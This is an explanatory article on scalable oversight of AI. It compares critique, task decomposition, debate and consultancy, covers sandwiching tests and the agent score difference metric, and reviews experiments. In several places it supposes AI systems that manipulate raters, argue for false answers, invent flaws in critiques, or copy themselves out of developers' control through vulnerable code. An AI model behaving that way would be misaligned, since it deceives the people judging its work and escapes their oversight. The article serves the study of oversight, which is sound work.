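# Should AI oversight methods be ranked against each other or combined?

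## Critique, decomposition and debate, and two views of how they relate

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how a weaker judge can accurately supervise a more capable AI system. The judge, who evaluates the system's work, is a person or a weaker model standing in for one. The survey *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) sorts existing proposals into three types. Task decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. Critique has a model state what is or isn't wrong with an answer. Debate has two models argue before the judge. Some researchers treat these methods as competitors and measure which yields the most accurate verdicts, while others combine them into a single system.

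### Why a judge needs help

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training uses the ratings as a reward signal to make highly rated kinds of answer more common. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, which no single person can carry out or judge. The real outcome takes years to appear, which is too slow, and optimising hard for an easy substitute such as user satisfaction may produce a system that manipulates its users into giving high ratings. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues describe a more everyday version of the problem, in which a model can learn to write answers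 that look good but contain systematic flaws because evaluators do not check carefully. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues call for supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model is trying to mislead.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes two uses of a verdict. It can serve as the reward in a training method, or as a check at the moment of use that determines whether somebody accepts a particular answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much of the field has training in mind, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this use directly by labelling a stronger model's answers with a weaker judge's verdicts. The use affects which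 errors matter. Training can often average out a judge's random errors, but if the judge errs whenever an answer has tidy formatting, the model will learn to format its answers tidily. When the verdict only decides whether to accept one answer, both kinds of error are equally harmful.

### One report under three methods

Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system whether a screening programme reduces deaths. The system returns a 120-page report with forty tables and concludes that the programme does. One table, on mortality, swaps the figures for screened and unscreened patients, and correcting them reverses the conclusion. The judge is a civil servant who has one afternoon to review the report. She can check a table against the ministry's records in ten minutes, so checking all forty would take nearly seven hours, and she does not know which tables the conclusion depends on.

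In critique, a model reads the question and the report and writes a short text naming a flaw. Here, the critic model writes that the mortality table contradicts the ministry's records. The civil servant opens the records, confirms the objection and rejects the report. Saunders and colleagues state the assumption behind this method, which is that judging a critique is easier than judging the original work. For instance, confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it. Their models wrote critiques of summaries, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

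In the same experiments, the critic always produced a critique, even of a perfect answer, so the researchers also trained the model to estimate whether an answer was flawed and whether a given critique was valid. Without a filter like this, the civil servant could spend an afternoon reading trivial complaints. The researchers also found no clear trend of the model's ability to critique answers catching up with its ability to tell good answers from bad, which suggests that a model may have information about a flaw but fail to describe it.

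In decomposition, the judge answers a question by combining the answers to smaller ones. In the version that Christiano and colleagues call iterated amplification, a person asks a copy of the model a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then combines the answers. The civil servant might first ask which tables the conclusion depends on, and learn that there are three. She might then ask whether each table's figures match the records, and finally whether the conclusion still holds with the corrected figures. Nobody has to read all 120 pages, because each question concerns only a small part of the document. In training, the model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a better assistant for the next round, so the combined answers it learns from also improve.

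Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Amplification learned them almost as quickly as ordinary training on the true answers, and it needed tens of thousands of example decompositions where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems well. In the ministry's case, if the answer to the first subquestion omits the mortality table, the verdict will be wrong even if every later answer is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that some subquestions in research remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. Splitting still helps as long as each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but the paper leaves open how far that holds for alignment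 research.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a zero-sum game in which two models are trained to win. Both models receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. In the ministry's case, the first debater says that the report's conclusion holds, and the second says that it fails and points to the mortality table. The first replies that the table covers a different age group, and the second quotes the line in the records that gives the same age group. The civil servant looks up that line. She has followed only one chain of argument through the report, but this can be enough if both debaters are strong, because each had an incentive to steer towards the other's weakest point.

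The three authors came upon debate while trying to understand amplification better, and they explain it as critique carried further. A critic's objection may itself be mistaken, the objection to the objection may be mistaken too, and debate lets the exchange run until it reaches something the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues express this in the language of complexity theory. Write *H* for the judge, *q* for the question, *x* for an answer and *y* for an objection:

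- Judging an answer without help asks whether ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*): is there an answer that the judge accepts?
- Adding one objection asks whether ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*): is there an answer that the judge still accepts whatever the opponent says against it?

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If *H* is a fast algorithm, the first line covers the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check once someone supplies them. A debate whose length may grow with the problem covers PSPACE, problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes, and "AI Safety via Debate" presents it as an analogy. With real judges, the method depends on the paper's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats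 as an empirical question. If the civil servant cannot tell a good reply about age groups from a bad one, the wrong side may win.

The methods overlap. The second debater's opening move is a critique, and the dispute over age groups is a subquestion. Amplification would give that subquestion to an independent copy of the model, while debate leaves it to a participant with a side to defend. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes critiques of critiques, which follow one line of argument deeper, as debate does, but leave the judge free to reject both sides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, describe critique and debate as families of protocols, and anyone measuring either method has to pick one protocol from its family. An oversight protocol here is a fixed procedure that sets which models speak, what the judge sees and how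 the verdict becomes a score.

### Testing a judge against answers it cannot see

Testing whether any of these methods works is difficult, because if nobody can tell whether the report is right, nobody can tell whether the civil servant's verdict on it was right. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this called sandwiching. The experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group has to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In one of her examples, people who cannot write code try to train a programming model to the standard that expert engineers would have reached. For the screening report, the civil servant would be the weak judge, and a statistician who had already found the swapped figures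 would say nothing until she had given her verdict.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified trial in 2022. They replaced the experts with existing answer keys and let people question a chatbot freely, with no formal protocol. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, people working alone got 57% right, the model at its best got 66%, and people with the model got 75%. On questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Each group had only five people, and the researchers dropped one from each for doing too well unaided, because the design requires judges who don't already know the answers. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible in real oversight. The trial is better evidence that sandwiching is practicable than that chatting with a model is a sound form of oversight,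 and Bowman and colleagues say much the same.

Later experiments relied even less on people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges and treated dataset labels as the correct answers. This made large experiments practical, but the model judges may make different mistakes than people would.

Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies record only whether the judge reached the right verdict. A civil servant who rejects the screening report over a misprint in chapter two scores as well as one who finds the error in the mortality table, but the first will do worse on the next report. Recchia and colleagues therefore provide datasets of long solutions in which experts have marked the actual error. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on his work at OpenAI, Leike (2024)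 argues that sandwiching will eventually stop working because it needs someone who knows better than the model, and in time there will be no such people. One alternative he suggests is to plant a flaw, so that the experimenter knows the altered version is very probably worse, but he adds that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

### Alternatives or parts

Once a common test exists, researchers can run several protocols through it and rank them, which treats the methods as alternatives. This is reasonable because judging time is limited, and each method was proposed with its own theoretical claim to superiority, which only a common test can settle. A ranking also isolates causes, whereas the designers of a system that combines a critic, decomposition and debate may not know which of them made it perform well. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built their benchmark partly to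 help researchers optimise for what they call the "best" protocol. Kenton and colleagues compared six procedures, including debate, consultancy (one model argues for an answer with no opponent) and a judge working alone, on nine tasks. More recently, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) introduces a protocol in which expert models reason together towards the truth, and measures it against debate as the "natural baseline".

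On the other view, the methods are parts to be combined. The screening report shows why someone might think so. A critic may overlook the mortality table, a decomposition may include no question about it, and a debate may reach it but the judge may then be unable to follow the rebuttal. These failures differ, and using one method does not rule out using another. Irving and colleagues already expected debate to need other algorithms beside it and called it important to know "how the various pieces interact". Cotra guessed that weak judges would need "some combination" of model assistance, splitting the problem up and simpler explanations from the model.

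Few authors argue that a developer should choose one protocol and discard the rest. Ranking mostly comes from benchmarks, where researchers score each protocol and so identify a winner, even if nobody meant to use it alone. Some people do argue explicitly for combining protocols. Jan Leike does so in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, on the ground that every extra way of catching a lie makes lying harder. In his 2024 talk, he wanted both a clean experiment comparing the methods and a plan to "stack" the useful ones. The disagreement is over what conclusions a ranking can support. A protocol that comes second may catch the errors that the winner misses, or it may catch the same ones more slowly, and separate average scores don't show which is true.

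### Three forms of combination

"Combining" covers at least three arrangements, and they go wrong in different ways.

In dependent stages, each stage works on the output of the one before it. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) gives an example. Two models debate whether an answer to a science question is correct, a weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and the labels are then used to train a stronger model. The last step relies on weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The hope is that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels will learn the intended task and not the supervisor's errors. If the debaters mislead the weak model, the wrong label enters the training data and no later stage checks it. The ministry would run the same risk if the critic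 were given only three chapters to read after decomposition and the mortality table was in a fourth.

Redundant checks apply several methods to the same answer, and any one of them can flag a problem. The critic, the decomposition and the debate would each check the whole report, so a miss by one method does no harm if another finds the table. This takes more work and produces more false alarms, and it helps less if all the methods run on the same underlying model and miss the same errors.

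Routing sends each task to the method likely to do best on it. The ministry might use decomposition for a report whose claims can all be traced to records, and debate for one that depends on a contested reading of the evidence. Leike's list of combinations includes a version of this that uses scalable oversight where people can supervise the work and generalization from easier tasks where they cannot. Routing therefore requires ranking the methods in advance for each kind of task.

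## How two oversight protocols are scored against each other

To rank two oversight protocols, researchers run both on questions whose answers they already know. They must choose the questions, the kind of advantage the model has over the judge, who picks the answer to defend, a baseline, and a measure of success. Each choice can change which protocol ranks higher.

### Tasks and gaps

Most experiments use questions with two possible answers. Kenton and colleagues, for example, kept the correct option and one wrong option for each question in multiple-choice datasets. The judge reads whatever the protocol provides and picks an answer. Judge accuracy is the share of these answers that match the answer key, so random guessing would score about 50%.

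The researchers also have to make the judge weaker than the model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a science-fiction story and argue over a question about it, but did not show the judge the story. Other experiments use a smaller or older model as the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some models a calculator that the judge lacked.

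A protocol's win means different things depending on whether the judge lacks information or ability. If the civil servant reviewing the screening report can't see the ministry's records, a debater who quotes the right line gives her the missing fact, and almost any protocol that passes on quotations will help her. If she has the records but doesn't know how to compare age groups, the quotation is not enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that in earlier reading experiments, debate's advantage over consultancy weakened once the judge could see the passage. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* concludes that missing information is a poor stand-in for missing ability.

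The choice of questions also affects the scores. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* uses only questions on which two expert models start with different answers, one of which is right. This suits a study of how models settle disputes, but it leaves out every question on which both models make the same mistake and the judge would get no warning from either model.

### Who picks the answer

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, the judge can question a single model, the consultant. In most experiments the researchers assign the consultant's answer, which is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues intend this to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

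Assigned consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant therefore scores 50%, whereas a judge in a debate always hears someone argue for the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that beating this baseline only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the judges' errors in consultancies between humans occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to point out.

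Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a harder baseline in which the model chooses its own answer. Training works as follows:

1. The model picks one side of a two-sided question.
2. It writes a justification for that side.
3. The judge reads both and says how likely the side is to be correct, and this probability becomes the model's reward.

After training, the developer takes whichever side the model picks as the final answer. Roger argues that if true answers are easier to justify convincingly than false ones, even a deceptive model will get more reward by choosing the truth, so training will push it to do that.

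Who chooses the consultant's answer can greatly change judge accuracy, even if the judge stays equally gullible. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after a consultant argues for it, and gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 after a consultant argues for that instead. Both figures are above one half, so the judge always sides with the consultant. If the researchers assign answers by coin toss, judge accuracy is 50%. If the consultant chooses, and picks the true answer nine times out of ten, accuracy is 90%. If training has taught the consultant that true answers are rewarded more, it will always pick them, and accuracy is 100%.

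Roger also describes a simple model in which open consultancy beats debate. The true answer is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reading of any one argument is very noisy. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy readings and is right only about half the time. An AI trained by open consultancy learns from many rewards which kind of answer does better on average, so it always picks the true one. Roger admits that some assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that placing the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing they are.

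Researchers who had used assigned consultancy replied to the post. One pointed out that developers could also use the reward from debate to train a model's choice of answer, so open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate. Roger agreed. Another argued that true answers aren't necessarily more convincing when the judge hears only one side. A consultant could write a plausible proof that √3 is rational as easily as a proof that it is irrational, and the judge would notice the problem only by comparing the two. If false answers are at least as convincing as true ones, a deceptive model can be wrong every time in open consultancy, while assigned consultancy still scores about 50%. Roger replied that nobody should be consulting AI systems on such questions, which is sensible advice but requires the developer to know which questions those are.

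The same exchange contains a good defence of the coin toss. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, which leaves little room for any protocol to improve on that. Starting from 50% makes it easier to see how much useful information the protocol gives the judge. Kenton and colleagues ran assigned and open versions of both protocols. On their reading tasks, debate scored higher when they assigned the answers, and open consultancy scored higher when the models chose. Their open consultancy was a milder test than Roger's because they did no training and only selected the runs in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given.

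The coin toss doesn't show whether the judge can resist deferring to a model that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with questions that the model answered with 75% accuracy, and told participants that it was right most of the time. They think a protocol should have to beat simple deference to the model, and the simple protocols they tried showed no overall advantage. They also reanalysed the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot outscored both the chatbot alone and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't, which would raise accuracy without anyone detecting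 a chatbot error.

### The case against judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use this problem to argue against judge accuracy as a measure. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its answer and the judge always believes it. If the model is truthful 90% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time. OpenTrust could therefore score higher than any real protocol that pairs a strong model with a weak judge, even though it involves no oversight. The 90% figure is realistic. When the researchers let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its answer on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct one more than 90% of the time.

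Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which compares the rewards that a model would receive for arguing each answer. Let *T* be the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and let *F* be the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that. Then

ASD = log *T* − log *F*

with natural logarithms. The two probabilities come from separate runs of the protocol, so they need not add up to 1. Under OpenTrust both are 1, and the ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0. The model gains nothing by telling the truth, however often it happens to do so. In the paper's own example the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, which gives log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. A positive value means that the protocol rewards truth more than falsehood, and a negative value means that it rewards lying.

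A judge who sees no arguments, called NaiveJudge, can also serve as a baseline under this measure. The judge states a probability, and the model scores higher by agreeing with what the judge already believes, so the ASD is the judge's log-odds on the true answer. In simultaneous debate between identical models, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so *T* and *F* do add up to 1, and the ASD carries the same information as a score for the judge's accuracy. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to earlier comparisons between versions of simultaneous debate, but it does apply to comparisons of debate with consultancy or some other protocol.

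*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* shows where the two measures might diverge. Its protocol lets expert models change their minds, and its theory assumes that once they agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer. The paper proves that accuracy then depends mostly on the experts and only weakly on the judge. If both experts were trying to mislead, a judge following this rule would believe them just as readily, much as in OpenTrust. The paper assumes that its experts generally reason reliably. According to the paper, dishonest models would threaten both its protocol and debate.

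ASD also misses some of the judge's errors. In the example with 0.8 and 0.6, the judge accepts the lie. That may be tolerable in training, where the model learns that the truth earns a higher reward, but it would be a failure if the verdict decided whether the ministry relied on a report. A judge who gave the two answers probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06 would reject both, yet the ASD would be the same. ASD is therefore suitable when the verdict is used as a reward, while judge accuracy remains relevant when the verdict is a final check, provided that the test includes enough wrong answers.

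### The benchmark experiment

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution for each. GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The models arguing before it were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

The researchers compared four kinds of protocol. NaiveJudge gave the judge no argument. In "Propaganda", which represents a simple form of training on human feedback, the judge read one model's argument for one side. Consultancy also presented one side but allowed questions, and debate presented both sides. They also varied the number of turns, who spoke first in consultancy, and whether debaters spoke simultaneously or in sequence.

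| Protocol | Turns | ASD | Expected judge score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, simultaneous | 4 | 1.423 | −0.142 | 1.591 |
| Debate, sequential | 2 | 1.387 | −0.151 | 1.960 |
| Debate, simultaneous | 2 | 1.383 | −0.158 | 0.674 |
| Debate, sequential | 4 | 1.366 | −0.156 | 1.130 |
| NaiveJudge | – | 1.235 | −0.238 | – |
| Propaganda | – | 1.229 | −0.341 | 12.063 |
| Consultancy, judge starts | 2 | 0.367 | −0.545 | −1.709 |
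| Consultancy, consultant starts | 2 | 0.348 | −0.562 | 6.822 |
| Consultancy, consultant starts | 4 | 0.327 | −0.629 | 1.870 |
| Consultancy, judge starts | 4 | 0.283 | −0.626 | −7.164 |

These figures use Brier scores, which penalise the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, because logarithmic scores become infinite when a judge gives a probability of zero. On this scale ASD runs from −2 to 2. The slope shows how ASD changes as models become better at earning reward, so a positive slope is a hopeful sign for stronger models. The expected judge score estimates the quality of the judge's verdicts, assuming that models argue more often for the answer that earns more reward, and a score of 0 is perfect. Under that assumption, an ASD of 1.4 implies that models argue for the true answer about 80% of the time, and 0.35 implies about 59%.

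Debate came first on both ASD and expected judge score, but its lead over NaiveJudge, which uses no argument, was modest. By the formula, NaiveJudge's 1.235 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.81 on the true answer, and the best debate result to about 0.86. Propaganda tied with NaiveJudge on ASD but was clearly worse on judge score, so whether its one-sided argument counts as harmful here depends on the measure.

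Consultancy did far worse than giving the judge no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning a model leaves the judge open to manipulation, because the judge can question the model in consultancy but not in Propaganda. But they also gave the consultants different instructions. They told consultants that their sole goal was to convince the judge, whether or not their arguments were correct. They told debaters and Propaganda models that they faced an opponent, although Propaganda models had none. These instructions may partly explain consultancy's low score.

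The calculator may have mattered less than the design suggests. The instructions for writing wrong solutions called for conceptual errors and advised against arithmetic ones, because strong models would have calculators. A calculator does little to expose a conceptual error, such as subtracting when the problem calls for addition. The consultancy slopes, which range from about −7 to 7, are also too erratic to support a forecast.

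Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, who presented the work at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, call the experiment small and demonstrative. They acknowledge that an empirical benchmark cannot replace a mathematical guarantee, that they could test only existing models, and that protocols might do well only where answer keys exist. The most serious limitation is that they simulated dishonesty by prompting, because a model told to defend a wrong answer may argue differently from one that deceives without being told to.

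There is some evidence that this difference matters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions before having them debate, and found them more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. If the same holds for factual questions, models prompted to argue for false answers are less persuasive than models that believed those answers would be, and ASD will overstate the advantage of truth. Kenton and colleagues similarly worry that training models to be honest may make them worse at arguing for false answers. However, in direct comparisons, raters in the 2025 study judged the arguments that went against a model's beliefs to be of higher quality.

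### Uneven errors and unequal costs

When a model writes its own answers, most of them may be right, so a judge can score well by approving everything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 to avoid rewarding this. F1 for a class, such as "incorrect answers", is twice the number of answers the judge correctly puts in that class, divided by the sum of the number it puts there and the number that belong there. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers.

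One oversight protocol can score higher than another on accuracy but lower on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who approves all 100 under the first protocol is 80% accurate. Their F1 is 0.89 on correct answers but 0 on incorrect ones, so their macro-F1 is 0.44. Under the second protocol, a more careful judge approves 60 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the 20 incorrect ones. This judge is only 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.69.

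Macro-F1 still treats wrongly approved and wrongly rejected answers symmetrically within its two classes, though they are not equally harmful in training. The same paper points out that approving flawed work teaches a model that the flaw is acceptable, whereas rejecting good work only withholds a reward. Macro-F1 also depends on the mistakes current models make, so it doesn't measure how well the judge would do against a model looking for the most convincing lie, which ASD is meant to estimate.

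A fair comparison also has to account for computation. With equal numbers of turns, a debate uses twice as many model-written arguments as a consultancy. Khan and colleagues had their models draft 16 versions of an argument and keep the best. Any of this extra computation might improve verdicts on its own, which is why *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also tried adding a second consultant. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models debating each other on reasoning tasks did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

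Researchers should count the judge's time separately. Suppose the civil servant needs ten minutes to read a critique of the screening report and fifty to follow a debate about it. Critique leaves her forty minutes, enough to check four tables against the records. A fair comparison would let her do that or give her more critiques to read. If judge time is plentiful and computing power is scarce, researchers should instead give both protocols the same amount of computing power, which may change the ranking.

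### Scoring critique, decomposition and combinations

ASD is simplest to apply when researchers can tell a model which answer to defend. But in self-critique, the critic may have no assigned side, and in iterated amplification, a model answering a subquestion may not know the main question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list both as existing protocols but tested neither. Their definition of a protocol would include them, since it covers any program that calls a model, perhaps calls others, and then gets a probability from the judge. They treat the assigned answer as a stand-in for honest or dishonest behaviour more generally, and suggest that answers could be graded by quality instead of divided into true and false.

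For critique, researchers could score the model that wrote the work and leave the critic unchanged. They would give the civil servant a sound report and a flawed one, each with the critic's comments. If the civil servant accepts the sound report with probability 0.7 and the flawed one with probability 0.2, the ASD is log 0.7 − log 0.2 ≈ 1.25. But a developer may train the critic as well, and if it can get as much reward for an invented flaw as for a real one, training gives it no incentive to be honest. The critic therefore needs its own score, which would compare its rewards for valid and invalid critiques. If one model writes both the report and the critique, the dishonest run should include a dishonest critic. The civil servant might then accept the flawed report as readily as the sound one, and the ASD would fall to zero.

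Decomposition is harder to score this way because, in iterated amplification, the model learns to reproduce the person's combined answer rather than to persuade a judge. The closest match is NaiveJudge, where a model does best by agreeing with what the judge believes. On that reading, if the civil servant's combined answers leave her 90% sure of the right conclusion, the ASD is log 0.9 − log 0.1 ≈ 2.2. The difficult part is simulating dishonesty. If one copy of the model lies by leaving out the mortality table, the other copies' answers might expose it, but if every copy lies, they may tell a consistent false story. Researchers would have to say which case they tested, because the two could give very different scores.

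A combination of methods can count as a single protocol under the same definition. For example, Roger suggests giving the judge of a debate an open consultant's reasoning as additional evidence. Researchers could compute one ASD for this combination and compare it with debate alone using the same resources. The score would cover only the reward at the verdict, so it would not include errors introduced if a developer then trained another model on those verdicts. Researchers also could not tell from a single score which component had helped.

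Averaging can also understate the value of redundant checks, whose purpose may be to catch a rare but serious lie. Suppose adding a critic to a debate raises the ASD from −1 to 1 on two questions out of 100 and changes nothing else. The system now rewards the truth instead of lies on those two questions, but the average rises by only 0.04, the same as the difference between two and four turns of simultaneous debate in the GSM8K experiment. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at the worst ASD values in future work, because a single piece of undetected vulnerable code could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

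## What the direct comparisons have found

Researchers have compared debate with consultancy many times, and debate usually wins. Results are more mixed when debate is compared with a judge working alone. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the earlier debate experiments as broadly measuring how debate changes judge accuracy relative to consultancy. The best-known of those experiments hid the text under discussion from the judge.

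### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In the first attempts, in 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, as Kenton and colleagues recount. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested longer debates with practised debaters. They used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, keeping only those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal.

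The judge decided when to stop. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Going from 70% to 90% sure of the right answer offsets the penalty for about seven extra rounds, so judges had reason to continue only while they were learning something.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters and better-trained judges to make fewer of these mistakes. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that the difference did not appear because GPT-4 was not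 yet good enough at either deceiving or arguing.

A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues found a clear advantage for debate over consultancy with AI debaters. They capped every transcript at 900 words, so that two debaters together could write no more than one consultant. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Language models acting as judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. A model that could read the whole story scored about 92%.

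The researchers also made the models more persuasive, mainly by keeping the best of several drafts. As the models became more persuasive, judge accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. Greater skill helped debaters more when they defended the right answer, but it helped consultants more when they defended the wrong one. If this pattern held generally, debate's lead over consultancy would grow as models improved.

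Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the QuALITY results. Extra rounds did not raise accuracy, which suggests that rebuttal, the main theoretical attraction of debate, contributed little. Judges also did better with the verified quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The benefit may therefore have come mostly from having two opponents select evidence and from quotation-checking software, which a judge of a future system might not have.

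### Tasks where the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage extended beyond tasks that hide a text from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three reading tasks, only the debaters or consultant saw the article. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and images, the judge saw the same question they did. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

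On the reading tasks, debate beat both consultancy and answering without the article, although Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate. Judges, including the weakest, did best when they read the article themselves. If a civil servant reviewing a report has time to read the relevant records, this result favours giving her the records over staging a debate about them.

On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over a judge working alone mostly disappeared:

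- GPT-3.5 did better with debate. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time if debate made no difference.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse.

One result with a p-value of 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence. On the image task, debate and direct answering again scored too closely to tell which was better. The Gemma 7B result fits Irving and Askell's 2019 suggestion, cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

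Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve came from a logic task, and in eleven of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opposing argument, but the judge did not use this information. Better debaters would do little to prevent this kind of error. The researchers suggest training judges to assess debates, since developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly.

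The ranking of the protocols was less clear when the model chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the model's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. Which protocol is better therefore depends partly on how often the model is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

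### Later evidence from people and newer models

Kenton and colleagues used only models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested people, without hiding a text from them, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten developments that few people know well. One pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair in three short turns. Each participant chose a claim, read one debate and chose again.

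Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (*p* = 0.028). With consultancy, it did not change meaningfully, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. Starting accuracy was low partly by design, because the researchers wanted about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. The two groups differed by ten points at the start and nine at the end, and with about 100 people per experiment on average, a nine-point gap could be chance. The results are better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it beats consultancy by any particular amount. The 57.6% accuracy with debate is also far from reliable for questions with two possible answers.

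After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a related claim to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the *p*-value for the increase was 1.0, so the experiment doesn't statistically support that conclusion.

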